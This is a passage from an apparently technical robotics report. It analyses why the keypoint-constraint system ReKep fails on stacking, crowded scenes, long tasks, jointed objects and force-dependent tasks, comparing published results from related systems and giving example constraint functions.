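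Both systems are described as having high success rates on the simple pick-and-place task, but ReKep succeeded in only 40 per cent of those trials and ManiAgent in 90 per cent. ManiAgent succeeded in 21 more trials than ReKep on this task, 21 more in the crowded scene, 23 more in stacking and 27 more with the ingredients. A fault that affected every task, such as poor grasping or badly placed keypoints, could therefore account for most of the difference. Problems specific to stacking or long plans would then explain less than the low scores suggest.

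ReKep succeeded in 6 of 24 trials with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, while ManiAgent's successes rose from 16 to 22 with the newer model. If badly written functions had caused most of ReKep's failures, a stronger model should have helped. The samples are small, but they suggest that the main cause was the keypoints or the execution.

### A target above the block

Yang and colleagues say that ReKep could not generate an effective target position directly above "the block to be stacked". If they mean the block underneath, the constraint language can easily state that position. The published prompt even uses putting a red block on a blue one as an example, with three stages: grasp, align and release. For two 4 cm cubes, the constraint for the align stage could be:

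```python
# assumed keypoints: 0 = centre of the red block's top face,
# 1 = centre of the blue block's top face
def stage2_subgoal_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    target = keypoints[1] + np.array([0, 0, 0.045])
    return np.linalg.norm(keypoints[0] - target)
```

This holds the red block 5 mm above the blue one, ready for release. The VLM has to estimate the block's height from the image, but the function is no harder than the one that puts a spout above a cup.

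The function fails if a keypoint lies on the wrong face. Suppose point 1 is in the middle of the blue block's front face, 2 cm forward of the top centre and 2 cm below it. The target moves by the same amounts, so the robot tries to push the red block 1.5 cm into the blue one. Even at the right height, a 2 cm overhang would put the red block's centre of mass over the edge, and it could fall off. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in their own system, whose detector often put a block's centre on its side. They solved it by using the grasp detector's positions.

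The solver could also miss a correct target, which would be an execution failure. ReKep penalises a held object for coming close to other surfaces, but stacking requires this. If the penalty outweighs the last centimetre or two of constraint violation, the solver may stop with the red block too high, and the block may bounce when the gripper opens. Yang and colleagues do not publish ReKep's programs or planned positions, so readers cannot tell which of these explanations applies.

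Their phrase may instead refer to the block that the robot is about to pick up. A careful robot often moves to a point above an object before descending to grasp it. The language can express this too, by measuring the distance from the end-effector to a point 10 cm above the block. But the VLM cannot add this as a separate step, because the published prompt allows only one constraint in a grasping stage and forbids other stages from mentioning the end-effector.

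### The direction of a grasp

The prompt gives each function only one point on the gripper, and that point can be in the same place whether the robot grasps from the side or from above. A second point, on the wrist, would distinguish the two grasps.

Huang and colleagues explicitly allow keypoints on the robot's arm. Let g be a point between the fingertips and w a point on the wrist directly behind it. The following constraint requires the gripper to point downwards to within 15 degrees of vertical:

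f = cos 15° − (w_z − g_z) / ‖w − g‖

The solver could predict both points exactly, because they move rigidly with the gripper. The missing grasp orientation therefore comes from a rule in the prompt. Lifting that rule would require changing the software as well as the prompt, so that each function receives the extra point.

ReSem3D, a related system, already supplies such information. The cost functions that a model writes from its *costfunc building prompt* can read the gripper's orientation as well as its position. In one example, the robot has to hold a marker vertically, and the code adds a cost for the angle between one of the gripper's axes and the vertical.

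ReKep chooses the grasp orientation outside the constraint program. On the real robots, it used the AnyGrasp proposal nearest the chosen keypoint, even if that proposal was poor, whereas ManiAgent uses the highest-scoring proposal near the object. ReKep's released code has no grasp detector and favours reaching from above, which usually suits a block on a table.

Yang and colleagues do not say which version of ReKep they tested, so their explanation could mean either that it had no detector or that it had one and chose badly from its proposals. In both cases, the grasp could fail even if the program was correct. A 4 cm cube is 5.7 cm across the diagonal, so a gripper that comes straight down with its fingers at the wrong angle can turn the block or fail to grip it.

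### Crowded objects and missing ingredients

For the crowded scene, Yang and colleagues report that ReKep's keypoints often did not line up with the target object, which led to failed grasps. ReKep's merging step could well cause this. Two 4 cm objects with a 3 cm gap between them have centres 7 cm apart, which is less than the 8 cm merging distance in the ReKep paper. ReKep uses the centre of each merged group as the final candidate, and that centre can lie between the two objects. If so, this is a keypoint error that a smaller merging distance could fix.

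ReKep gathered the recipe ingredients in none of its 42 trials. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long-horizon reasoning, but repeated mechanical failures would have a similar effect. ReKep completed the simple pick-and-place in 40 per cent of trials. At that success rate per move, a recipe that took two such moves would succeed about 7 times in 42 trials, one that took three about 3 times, and one that took four about once. If the recipe took several moves, mechanical failures alone might therefore explain the result. A count of the ingredients delivered before each failure would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only whether each trial succeeded.

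### A breakfast tray in ten stages

Huang and colleagues had already found that ReKep struggled with long tasks. As a stress test, they had their two-arm robot prepare a breakfast tray:

1. Grasp the tablecloth.
2. Place it inside the tray.
3. Grasp the bread.
4. Place it on the cloth.
5. Grasp the mug with one arm and the teapot with the other.
6. Align them.
7. Pour the tea.
8. Place the mug in the tray.
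9. Grasp both handles of the tray.
10. Lift the tray and hand it to a person.

The automatic pipeline could not generate all the correct keypoints or the full sequence of correct constraints. With so many objects in view, the point tracker also lost some of the required points. Huang and colleagues therefore marked the points and wrote the constraints by hand. Instead of tracking the keypoints continuously, they detected them again at the start of each stage. With these changes, the system could "reasonably perform the task". They present this as a case study and give no success rate.

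The automatic system fails at the breakfast tray task through a combination of keypoint errors, errors in the written program and lost tracks. Huang and colleagues changed all three parts of the system together, so the test doesn't show which mattered most. It does show that the constraint language can describe a ten-stage task well enough for a robot to carry it out at least once, so length alone doesn't make a task impossible to describe in the language.

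Longer programs are less likely to be fully correct. If GPT-4o wrote each stage correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten stages would be correct in only 35 per cent of programs. Later stages also depend on where earlier ones leave the objects. The bread goes on a cloth that the robot has just moved and probably creased, so the cloth's position in the first image is of little use. Detecting the points again before each stage deals with that problem, but if a person moved the mug during a stage, the robot would not notice until the next one.

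### Going back without adding a step

A ReKep program has a fixed list of stages. When a path constraint fails, the system steps back through the list one stage at a time until it reaches a stage whose path constraints all hold, and it solves that stage again from the current positions.

This works when the robot can fix the problem by repeating a step it has just done. If a person pulls the teapot out of the gripper and the program checks the grasp, the robot returns to the grasping stage and picks the teapot up again.

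However, the search cannot go back past the most recent grasp, even if the problem arose earlier, because the prompt gives grasping stages no path constraints that could fail.

Suppose a robot is building a tower of three blocks. It puts red on blue in stages 1 to 3, then grasps green in stage 4, aligns it above red in stage 5 and releases it in stage 6. Stage 5 has a path constraint that red must remain on blue, and somebody knocks red onto the table while the robot is carrying green. The robot goes back to stage 4, grasps green again and moves on to stage 5, where the constraint is still violated. It could repeat this loop forever without touching the red block. Without the path constraint, the robot would still fail to build the tower. It would stack green on red wherever red had landed, because the target follows the red block's keypoint.

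Without the prompt rule, stage 4 could include the same constraint. With suitable constraints in stages 2 and 3 as well, the robot could return to stage 1 and pick up the red block. But it would still be holding the green block, and the program has no stage for setting that block aside. If the software opens the gripper before each grasp, the green block would drop from wherever the gripper is.

The robot needs a new step, but no constraint function can add one to the sequence, whichever keypoints it uses. By this report's definitions, this is a language limit because the fixed sequence is part of ReKep's formulation rather than its prompt. Huang and colleagues list the fixed sequence among the system's limitations, explaining that replanning with different stages would require running keypoint proposal and the VLM at a high frequency, which takes too much computation.

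That objection applies to constant replanning. A system could instead ask the VLM for a new program only after backtracking has failed, say, twice in a row. A pause of several seconds would matter little for a tower of blocks, but it might matter for a tilted teapot.

### A pen holder with an apple in it

Another comparison suggests that better keypoints alone do not produce better plans. In *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every system precise, hand-marked keypoints. They used GPT-4o throughout and ran each system ten times on eight tasks with an xArm6 robot.

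The study tests ReKep's plans rather than its constraint solver. Xu and colleagues converted each plan by hand, using five ready-made actions: pick up, put on, put into, open and close. A person also replaced ReKep's point tracking and its mechanism for returning to earlier stages.

The paper's own system, EToT, builds a copy of the scene in a physics simulator and tries several plans there. When a simulated plan fails, the VLM uses images of the failure to revise the plan before the real arm moves. The other two systems in the comparison build on ReKep. One prompts GPT-4o to reason about the scene and possible problems before writing the plan. The other, called Reflect in the comparison, adds a check after each action. If the action fails and the available actions allow a recovery, a person writes the recovery plan.

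| Task | What the plan had to take into account | ReKep | ReKep with reasoning | Reflect | EToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | The door would knock a ball off the desk | 0 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Put a pen in a holder | The black holder tips over and the white one does not | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Pick up a holder | It slips when grasped from the side | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Close a drawer | A toy inside is too tall | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
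| Pick up a tennis ball | A person puts the chosen ball out of reach | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Put a pen in a holder | An apple blocks the white holder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Put a holder and an apple on the drawer | The apple must go into the holder last | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Store an apple and a ball | Only the ball fits in the closed drawer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Total of 80 | | 13 | 31 | 53 | 71 |

The arm probably caused few of ReKep's 67 failures. EToT used the same arm and actions and failed nine times, eight times because of execution or depth-measurement errors.

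Marking the points by hand rules out missing and misplaced candidates, but the VLM can still choose the wrong one. ReKep's 5 successes with the two holders and 4 with the two grasps are about what random choice would give. Picking the wrong holder counts as a keypoint error here, although GPT-4o could locate both holders and the difficulty was predicting which would tip. In the grasp task, people had marked one point for the side grasp and another for the grasp from above, so a program could select a grasp direction indirectly by choosing a point.

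The occupied holder is a different kind of failure. The apple was visible from the start, and the VLM could have written a ReKep program that lists the necessary stages in order: grasp the apple, set it down, grasp the pen and put it in the holder. Leaving out the first two stages is an error in writing the constraints.

When the model reasoned first, ReKep's successes rose from 0 to 8 on each of the microwave and drawer tasks, with the same keypoints and model. A better prompt can therefore correct some of these omissions. Reasoning first barely helped with the occupied holder, where ReKep succeeded once.

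ReKep's format does not seem to have caused the omissions. When Xu and colleagues removed the step in which EToT revises its plan after a simulated failure, EToT also scored 0 out of 10 on the microwave, the drawer, the occupied holder and both tasks that involved storing or moving an apple. The plans GPT-4o produced from one image rarely accounted for these problems, whether it wrote constraints or a list of named actions. A later model might do better, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

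Reflect also describes two cases in which the robot tried to put the pen into the occupied holder and the pen slipped away. In one, the pen stopped within reach and the recovery plan worked. In the other, it stopped too far from the arm. ReKep's procedure for going back to an earlier step would not have been enough even with the pen in reach, because the robot would have picked it up and pushed it against the apple in the holder again.

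### When the chosen ball is no longer available

The tennis-ball task comes closest to testing the fixed sequence itself. After the robot had committed to one of two balls, a person put that ball in a holder, where the robot could not grasp it with its available actions. The robot then had to take the other ball. Both versions of ReKep failed in all ten trials, and so did EToT when Xu and colleagues disabled its replanning. Reasoning at the start didn't help because the problem arose only after the robot had chosen a ball.

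If the VLM expected this to happen, it could prepare for it with a single function:

```python
# assumed keypoints: 0 and 1 = the two balls, 2 = centre of the holder's opening
def grasp_free_ball(end_effector, keypoints):
    costs = []
    for ball in (0, 1):
        reach = np.linalg.norm(end_effector - keypoints[ball])
        overlap = max(0, 0.08 - np.linalg.norm(keypoints[ball] - keypoints[2]))
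        costs.append(reach + 10 * overlap)
    return min(costs)
```

The cost reaches zero only when the gripper is at a ball that is not in the holder. The language allows this choice, but the prompt requires a grasping constraint to tie the end-effector to one keypoint. Huang and colleagues have a practical reason for this rule, since their grasp routine finds the proposal nearest to one particular point and could not use a function that refers to two.

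The function also covers only the two balls and the holder in the first image. If the person had instead taken both balls away and brought a new one, the robot would have needed a new image and a new program.

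## Opening drawers, pressing buttons and seating plugs: joints and forces

Pan and colleagues also tested OmniManip on drawers, buttons, a laptop and a jar, but left ReKep's results for these six tasks blank. In a note under their table, they write that ReKep cannot handle them "due to its underlying principles". Huang and colleagues give a different reason for not testing jointed objects. They found that such tasks needed better spatial reasoning than the VLMs of the time had. They suggest that a program could still describe a joint by keeping a keypoint on a line for a drawer, or on a curve for a door.

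If the note is right that the constraint language can't express these tasks, a better VLM won't help. But Huang and colleagues think the main problem is that the VLM writes constraints incorrectly, which a later model might avoid.

| Successes out of ten | VoxPoser | CoPa | OmniManip, no check | OmniManip, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Close a drawer | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
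| Hammer a button | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Press a button | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Close a laptop lid | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Open a jar | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 16.7% | 26.7% | 45.0% | 61.7% |

OmniManip's constraints weaken the case that keypoint constraints are limited in principle. They consist of distances and angles, with no term for a joint or a force, and a ReKep function can compute the same quantities if it has enough keypoints. OmniManip may have better points and better tracking, but it doesn't use a richer kind of constraint.

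### Drawers that ReKep closed

Two other teams did run ReKep on jointed objects. In the *ZeroMimic* tests on a real kitchen drawer, ReKep closed it in 6 of 10 trials, as often as the team's own system. ReKep opened the drawer in none of 10 trials, while the team's system opened it in 8. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ReKep on a simulated box with a hinged lid. ReKep closed the box in 4 of 10 trials and opened it in 2, but the paper does not describe how the team adapted ReKep to the task.

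The method closed drawers, so it can handle at least one of the six tasks. For the kitchen drawer, the difference between the closing and opening results would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The person who steered the gripper through the grasps had also removed one obvious difficulty of opening, which is getting hold of the handle.

One likely reason for the gap is that closing a drawer has a visible target. The drawer is shut when its front meets the cabinet, so the program can move a point on one surface to a point on the other. To open the drawer, the program has to compute a position for the handle in the empty space in front of the cabinet. *ZeroMimic* attributes ReKep's failures across its four tasks mostly to wrong keypoints and to wrong constraints, which it blames on the VLM's limited spatial reasoning.

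Xu and colleagues replaced the drawer-closing part of the plans in the previous section with a ready-made action, so those plans are not evidence about joints. The researchers point out that ReKep's original prompt includes no operations on jointed objects.

### A line for a drawer

To keep a drawer handle on a line, a program needs the line's direction and one point on it. The obvious point is the handle's starting position, but a stateless function cannot store it. The VLM receives no coordinates, so it cannot write the position into the code as a number either.

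A program can use fixed keypoints instead of storing where the handle sits when the drawer is closed. If the cabinet frame has two keypoints level with the handle, one on each side and equally far from it, their midpoint marks that position. The drawer travels horizontally, at right angles to the frame.

```python
# assumed keypoints: 0 = drawer handle,
# 1 and 2 = cabinet frame to the left and right of the handle, at its height
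def handle_on_line(end_effector, keypoints):      # path constraint
    u = np.cross(keypoints[2] - keypoints[1], np.array([0, 0, 1]))
    u = u / np.linalg.norm(u)                     # points out of the cabinet
    offset = keypoints[0] - (keypoints[1] + keypoints[2]) / 2
    return np.linalg.norm(offset - np.dot(offset, u) * u) - 0.02

def drawer_open(end_effector, keypoints):         # sub-goal constraint
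    u = np.cross(keypoints[2] - keypoints[1], np.array([0, 0, 1]))
    u = u / np.linalg.norm(u)
    offset = keypoints[0] - (keypoints[1] + keypoints[2]) / 2
    return 0.20 - np.dot(offset, u)
```

The first function keeps the handle within 2 cm of the line. The second requires the handle to be at least 20 cm in front of the frame. Neither function requires a view of the sliding mechanism. *Articulate AnyMesh* (2025), which presents a system that turns 3D models into jointed ones, notes that this mechanism is often hidden.

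The functions tolerate small errors in keypoint placement. If the frame points are 40 cm apart and one is 2 cm too far forward, the line turns by about 3 degrees, which moves the target 1 cm sideways. Choosing points on the wrong part is a more serious error. If the VLM picks two corners of the drawer front instead of points on the frame, those corners move with the handle, so the distance in `drawer_open` stays the same however far the robot pulls, and the solver cannot find a pose that satisfies the constraint. On a cabinet whose drawer fronts cover the whole frame, the VLM would have to choose points on neighbouring drawers.

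Some drawer instructions do require remembering where the drawer started, such as "open the drawer 10 cm further." Suppose one drawer started closed and is now 10 cm open, while another started 10 cm open and hasn't moved. Their keypoints are in the same places, but only the first drawer meets the requirement. By the same-points test, this is a language limit. A small extension to the software would remove it by storing the keypoint positions at the start of each stage and passing them to every function.

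### A circle for a door

A door handle moves on a circle around the hinge. Let a and b be two keypoints along the hinge and u the direction from a to b, scaled to length 1. For any point p, the part of its position at right angles to the hinge is

r(p) = (p − a) − ((p − a) · u) u

The handle h stays on its circle, to within 2 cm, if these two functions are zero or less:

f₁ = | ‖r(h)‖ − R | − 0.02

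f₂ = | (h − a) · u − s | − 0.02

Here R is the handle's distance from the hinge and s its position along the hinge. Both are constant for a real door, but they are properties of the starting position, which the function can't look up. The VLM could guess them in metres from the image. Or it could measure them from a keypoint c on the frame beside the closed handle, using ‖r(c)‖ for R and (c − a) · u for s, with a correction of a few centimetres because the handle is not quite at the door's edge. The same point gives the opening angle. To require at least 60 degrees, the program can use

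f₃ = r(h) · r(c) / (‖r(h)‖ ‖r(c)‖) − 0.5

A program can also avoid R and s by keeping two points on the door's hinge edge next to two points on the frame, so that a rigid door can only swing around that edge. Each constraint is then a distance between two keypoints, the kind that VLMs write most often. But the two points in each pair are only a centimetre or two apart, so ReKep's merging step would combine them into one candidate, which would be a keypoint error.

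Picking out a hinge may not be especially hard for a VLM that has suitable points to choose from. *SPAGS* (2025), a system that reconstructs jointed objects in 3D, prompts a VLM to choose at least two points for the axis from an image with numbered points clustered around the joint. In the published example, the VLM picks two points along the hinge. One example is not enough to establish how often this works, and ReKep's candidate points come from clusters in the middle of surfaces, where hinges seldom are.

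*KAI* (2026) also describes joints through keypoints, training a model to predict how points on a jointed object will move. The training penalises changes in the distances between points on the moving part and, for sliding joints, points that move by different amounts. This supports the idea that relations between keypoints can describe a joint. But these relations compare positions at different times, and a ReKep function receives only the current positions.

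Huang and colleagues are therefore more accurate about drawers and doors. The language can describe both joints if the fixed parts have suitable keypoints. But better spatial reasoning alone would not be enough, because the proposal step may not supply those keypoints, and instructions that refer to an earlier position need an extra input.

The same explanation fits the laptop and the jar. To close the laptop, a program can bring the lid's front edge to the front edge of the base, much as it would fold a towel. To open the jar, it has to rotate the lid about its axis, and the angle turned is again measured from the starting position. Marks on the lid and jar would provide a reference for less than a full turn. The tracker would have trouble following any single point on a plain round lid as it turned.

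### Pressing a button

The function that brings the gripper to the teapot's handle could also bring it to a button, using a keypoint on the button instead. But the published prompt allows such a function only in a grasping stage. The prompt also requires the robot to grasp an object before moving any keypoint on it, which rules out pushing a button in. The VLM could call the press a grasp, but the robot would then try to close its fingers around the button.

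These rules come from the prompt, not the constraint language. Without them, the VLM could write the same function for a pressing stage, but the software would also have to close the fingers first. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that ReKep pushed a block successfully in 4 of 10 simulated trials, which suggests they either relaxed the rules or had the robot hold the block while moving it.

Hammering avoids the ban because the robot grasps the hammer in one stage and the program brings a keypoint on the hammer's head to the button in the next. The program can specify where the hammer should land but not how fast. Hammering was also OmniManip's weakest task of the six, with 4 successes in 10. OmniManip's distances and angles cannot specify a speed either.

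### Pushing harder without moving

A gripper can touch a button without pressing it hard enough. The constraint language cannot express how hard the gripper pushes on a fully seated plug, just as it cannot express how firmly the gripper holds the teapot's handle, because the parts are stiff and every visible point is in the same place at 1 newton and at 50.

For most plugs, though, the goal is to get the plug fully into the socket, and force is only a means to that. If friction stops the plug 3 mm short, its position differs from that of a fully inserted plug, so the constraint language can require the gap to close. If the tracker can't measure 3 mm, the result is an execution failure.

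Some tasks do have a force among their requirements. An eraser has to press on a whiteboard hard enough to remove the ink but not so hard that it damages the surface. If the force must stay between F_min and F_max, and the eraser has stiffness c, the positions at the two limits differ by

Δ = (F_max − F_min) / c

For a range of 5 to 20 newtons, a soft sponge that compresses 1 mm per newton gives a Δ of 15 mm. A function could then use the sponge's thickness as a proxy for force, if the sponge's stiffness were available to the VLM. With a felt eraser ten times as stiff, Δ is 1.5 mm, far too small for the tracker to measure reliably. With a hard plastic block, Δ is practically zero and the requirement becomes a language limit.

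### Five contact tasks measured

In the tests for *DualManip* (2026), a system that replans when the scene changes, ReKep inserted a computer's memory module in 1 of 15 trials and a graphics card in 4 of 15. OmniManip succeeded in 0 and 6 trials respectively, and DualManip in 4 and 7. These parts need both a firm push and accurate alignment, so the low success rates do not by themselves show that force is the problem.

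Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, tried to separate them by testing vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that turn images and an instruction directly into arm movements. VLAs are not keypoint programs and have no constraint functions, but the results are relevant because the researchers measured how far a robot gets on such tasks using vision and its own position, with and without a force sensor.

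The team gave a Franka arm five tasks: inserting a power plug, inserting a USB connector, inserting a key, pressing a button until it locked, and erasing a whiteboard. To make the key task a test of touch, they used keys that looked identical but differed in length, so the cameras could not show the correct depth. The lock also hid the key during insertion.

The table below gives each policy's success rate over 40 trials per task. The first column is for π0.5, a pretrained policy, after ordinary training on 100 demonstrations per task. For the second, the team changed the training to give more weight to small, precise movements. The third adds readings from a force sensor on the wrist, and the fourth replaces those readings with random noise in training and testing.

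| Task | Ordinary training | Precision training | Precision training and force | Force replaced with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plug | 30% | 50% | 57.5% | 40% |
| USB connector | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | Not reported |
| Button | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 17.5% |
| Key | 15% | 37.5% | 60% | 5% |
| Whiteboard | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | Not reported |

Plug insertion failed in two ways, which Parés-Morlans and colleagues call precision failures and force failures. In precision failures, the plug was misaligned and pressed against the rim of the socket. In force failures, the plug entered correctly but the robot stopped before the sharp rise in force that marks a fully seated plug.

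For the button and the key, the noise test exaggerates how much the force readings contributed. Noise cut success with the key from 60 to 5 per cent, but the policy with no force input succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials, so the noise evidently did harm of its own. The second and third columns give a better comparison, in which force added 22.5 percentage points for the key and 17.5 for the button. If force made no difference, a combined gap that large would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

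The key is also a practical example of the same-points test, because two keys can look alike and be at the same visible depth when only one has reached its stop. A keypoint program could not tell them apart, however well the VLM wrote it. Force readings added nothing for the USB connector, however, where the failures came from misalignment of less than a millimetre.

### Letting the controller supply the force

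The whiteboard results are the best argument for leaving force out of the program. The policy without a force sensor erased the mark in all 40 trials. Parés-Morlans and colleagues attribute this to the arm's compliant controller, which yields on contact like a spring and keeps a fairly steady pressure on the board. The other policies failed a few times because the eraser covered only part of the mark.

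Huang and colleagues' robots use a controller of this general type as well. A keypoint program could exploit it by placing the target slightly behind the surface. If the controller behaves like a spring of stiffness K, and the surface stops the gripper a distance δ short of its target, the gripper presses with a force of about

F = K · δ

With an illustrative K of 500 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm behind the board produces 5 newtons of force. The same springiness helps with joints. Suppose a robot opens a door by 60 degrees, pulling the handle in a straight line although it moves along an arc with a radius of 40 cm. The straight path runs up to 5.4 cm inside the arc, so the arm gives way and exerts a sideways force of up to about 27 newtons. A program may therefore open a door without a circle constraint, although the force might break a weak hinge.

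The program still doesn't specify how much force the task needs. It contains δ, but the stiffness K is set in the controller, so the same function presses twice as hard on a robot with twice the stiffness. The force also depends on how accurately the system has located the surface. If the board's measured position is off by 1 cm in either direction, the intended 5 newtons can become 0 or 10. That variation is acceptable on a whiteboard, but not for a button that locks only at 8 newtons.

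Another problem is that ReKep ends a stage once the gripper is close to its target pose. In the example above, the surface stops the gripper 1 cm short of the target. If the tolerance is 5 mm, the robot keeps pressing and the stage never ends. With the 3 cm tolerance in the released code, the stage can end while the gripper is still 2 cm in front of the board. No distance threshold makes the robot wait until a button has locked or a key has reached its stop.

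One stiffness setting may not suit a whole task either. *ForceVLA* (2025), which presents another learned policy with a force sensor, notes that gentle grasping, controlled insertion and sliding along a surface need different kinds of force control. The VLM could return a stiffness for each stage, outside the constraint functions. The robot could then hold an egg gently and later push a plug firmly, but it still could not detect whether the plug had seated.

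### A force input for constraint functions

A more direct solution is to pass the measured contact force F to each function along with the keypoints. The eraser's requirement then takes one line:

f = max(F_min − F, F − F_max)

The function is zero or less while the force stays in range. The solver and the rule for ending a stage would need the same changes as for the scale under the teacup, but here the spring formula could roughly model how the force responds to the gripper.

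More recent keypoint systems still use only geometric constraints. *EmboAlign* (2026), which uses constraints to choose among generated videos, defines a constraint exactly as ReKep does, with no input for force. *Robot-GST* (2026) lists distance, alignment, orientation and visibility as examples of what its constraints can express.

*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) includes a desired force in the robot's goal, but for a learned policy with no generated constraints. Lee and Lim draw the current force at each fingertip on the wrist camera's image and the desired force on an image of the goal. The robot's grip tightened consistently as the desired force increased. It grasped and lifted an egg in 70 per cent of trials and a toothpaste tube in 80 per cent, so specifying the force did not make the grasp reliable.

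Adding a force input would also mean that the VLM could write incorrect constraints for some requirements that the constraint language cannot currently express. The VLM would have to choose F_min and F_max for an eraser, an egg or a plug it had seen only in a picture, and the program would still run without an error message if a value were wrong by a factor of three.

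## Systems that use parts, fixed actions or demonstrations instead, and the failures they report

Adding an input such as force would leave most of ReKep unchanged, but other teams have replaced larger pieces, including the numbered points, the generated functions and the VLM itself. If a failure disappears when one piece is replaced, that piece probably caused it, but most of these systems change several pieces at once.

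### Named parts in place of numbered points

*GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces keypoint candidates with parts that GPT-4o names, such as "the handle of the teapot". An object detector finds the teapot, Segment Anything divides it into masks, and GPT-4o selects the mask that best fits the name. GPT-4o can also write code to trim the mask, for example to the edge of a door opposite the handle when the part is the hinge. The depth camera then supplies a cloud of 3D points for the part.

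GeoManip is a close relative of ReKep. The VLM still writes sub-goal and path constraints for a solver. But because each function receives whole point clouds, it can compute a direction from a single part. For n points pᵢ with mean p̄, it uses the covariance matrix

C = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(pᵢ − p̄)ᵀ / (n − 1)

The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue gives the long axis of a knife or a carrot, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue gives the direction perpendicular to a flat part.

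The system lifts several restrictions that caused problems for ReKep. A function can look up where a part was when the gripper grasped it, so it can express "open the drawer 10 cm further", which ReKep could not. The VLM can specify the gripper's approach direction. After a stage, GPT-4o can check the scene and decide whether to repeat it, for example until a cup is full.

Tang and colleagues compared GeoManip with ReKep in the OmniGibson simulator, with five trials per task.

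| Successes out of five | ReKep | GeoManip |
|---|---|---|
| Open a fridge | 0 | 4 |
| Type a requested letter | 0 | 2 |
| Put a pen in a holder | 3 | 4 |
| Cut a carrot | 1 | 2 |
| Total of 20 | 4 | 12 |

If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 2 per cent of the time. Most of the gap comes from the fridge and the keyboard. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the more detailed geometry, but the prompts also differ. GeoManip's prompt includes worked examples for opening a fridge door, pressing a button and cutting a cucumber, which closely resemble three of the four test tasks. ReKep's prompt has no examples for jointed objects. A fair test of whether named parts help would give both systems the same examples.

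On a real arm, GeoManip succeeded in 9 of 10 trials of picking and placing, 7 of pouring, 6 of opening or closing, and 4 of stirring. Those tests did not include ReKep.

### What goes wrong with named parts

Tang and colleagues list five causes of failure but do not report how often each occurred. The first two concern the camera, which may not show the part clearly or may produce a poor point cloud. These correspond to ReKep's keypoint errors.

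Systems that name parts can also misplace points. GeoManip computes a part's centre as the mean of its scanned points, and a single camera scans only the near side. For an upright cup 8 cm wide, seen from the side, the mean is about 3 cm closer to the camera than the true centre. An error of that size would matter little when placing a cup on a table, but a lot when inserting a peg.

The third cause is a part that is hard to describe, as a particular dent in a loaf of bread would be. ReKep avoids this problem because its VLM can select a keypoint by its number without having a name for that spot.

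The fourth cause, a missing constraint, is a constraint-writing error. In one demonstration, the robot grasped a banana too near its end and it slipped. After a user uploaded a video of the failure, the VLM added a constraint that kept the grasp near the middle. In another, the VLM wrote the wrong constraint, treating a box as a drawer and trying to pull the flap away from the centre. After receiving a video of a person opening the box, it rotated the flap around its edge instead. Both corrections needed a person to provide the right video.

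The last cause of failure is an action that words can't describe clearly. GeoManip first writes each constraint as a sentence and then translates the sentence into code. A movement can therefore fail at the first step even if a suitable function exists, so the failure isn't necessarily due to a limit of the constraint language.

The prompt also contains mistakes. One example function is meant to keep a knife blade parallel to the table, but it reads the table's points twice instead of reading the blade's, so it compares the table with itself and returns 5 wherever the knife is. A constant cost doesn't affect the solver's choice of pose, so a program that copied this function would run normally but leave the blade's angle unconstrained. GPT-4o may have corrected the mistake.

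The pouring example has a similar fault. The robot is told to go back to the tilting stage if the cup is full and to move on if it isn't, although the logic is correct later in the prompt. The example also tilts the pot by 30 degrees before asking about the cup. The fuller of the two teapots discussed earlier would release about 540 ml if held at that angle, so most cups would overflow before GPT-4o could stop the pour.

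GeoManip's axes also have no front or back, because the prompt reverses any axis whose largest component is negative. A flower could therefore go in upside down, as with the pen program's cross product, unless the VLM names two parts and requires the bloom to be above the stem.

### Code that checks constraints while another program moves the robot

An earlier system, *Code-as-Monitor* by Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), uses generated constraint code only to detect failures. While a separate control policy moves the arm, the code checks, for example, whether a pan is still level and a lobster is still in it. If a check fails, the robot stops, and GPT-4o receives the reason and plans a new sub-goal.

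The new sub-goal can be to pick up a block that fell off a tower, which ReKep's fixed sequence of stages did not allow.

The code receives points, lines and surfaces, which Zhou and colleagues call constraint elements. GPT-4o first writes the constraints in words. A segmentation model that the team trained for this purpose then marks the relevant parts in front and top views and chooses the type of element for each part. Software divides the space a part occupies into cells and keeps one representative point per cell. A surface gets at least three points, enough to compute its tilt. GPT-4o then receives the images with the elements numbered and writes the checks.

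The points therefore come from parts named in a constraint, whereas ReKep proposes its points before it generates the constraints. Zhou and colleagues criticise ReKep for this, saying that it is hard to represent the desired constraints precisely with its keypoints. Their code also receives the earlier positions of each element, so it can check whether an object has moved 2 cm or turned 180 degrees.

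Under severe disturbances, the reported success rate is 28.7 per cent higher than the baselines' and the execution time is 31.8 per cent shorter. These figures measure how well the robot recovers while another policy controls its movements, not how often GPT-4o would write a correct program for a solver.

Each check needs a tolerance, and it is unclear how a VLM should choose one. In the pan example, the code accepts a tilt of up to 15 degrees. An object on a flat surface starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt exceeds the coefficient of friction, μ. If μ is 0.2, the object slides at about 11 degrees, before the check detects a problem. If μ is 0.5, it does not slide until about 27 degrees, so the check stops the robot unnecessarily at tilts between 15 and 27 degrees. The code cannot calculate μ from the positions of the pan and lobster.

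A stricter tolerance isn't always safer, because a small tracking error can make a level pan appear tilted, as with the teapot, and stop the robot unnecessarily. The VLM would need to know how much the task can tolerate and how accurate the tracker is, neither of which is visible in a photograph.

### Ready-made actions in place of generated functions

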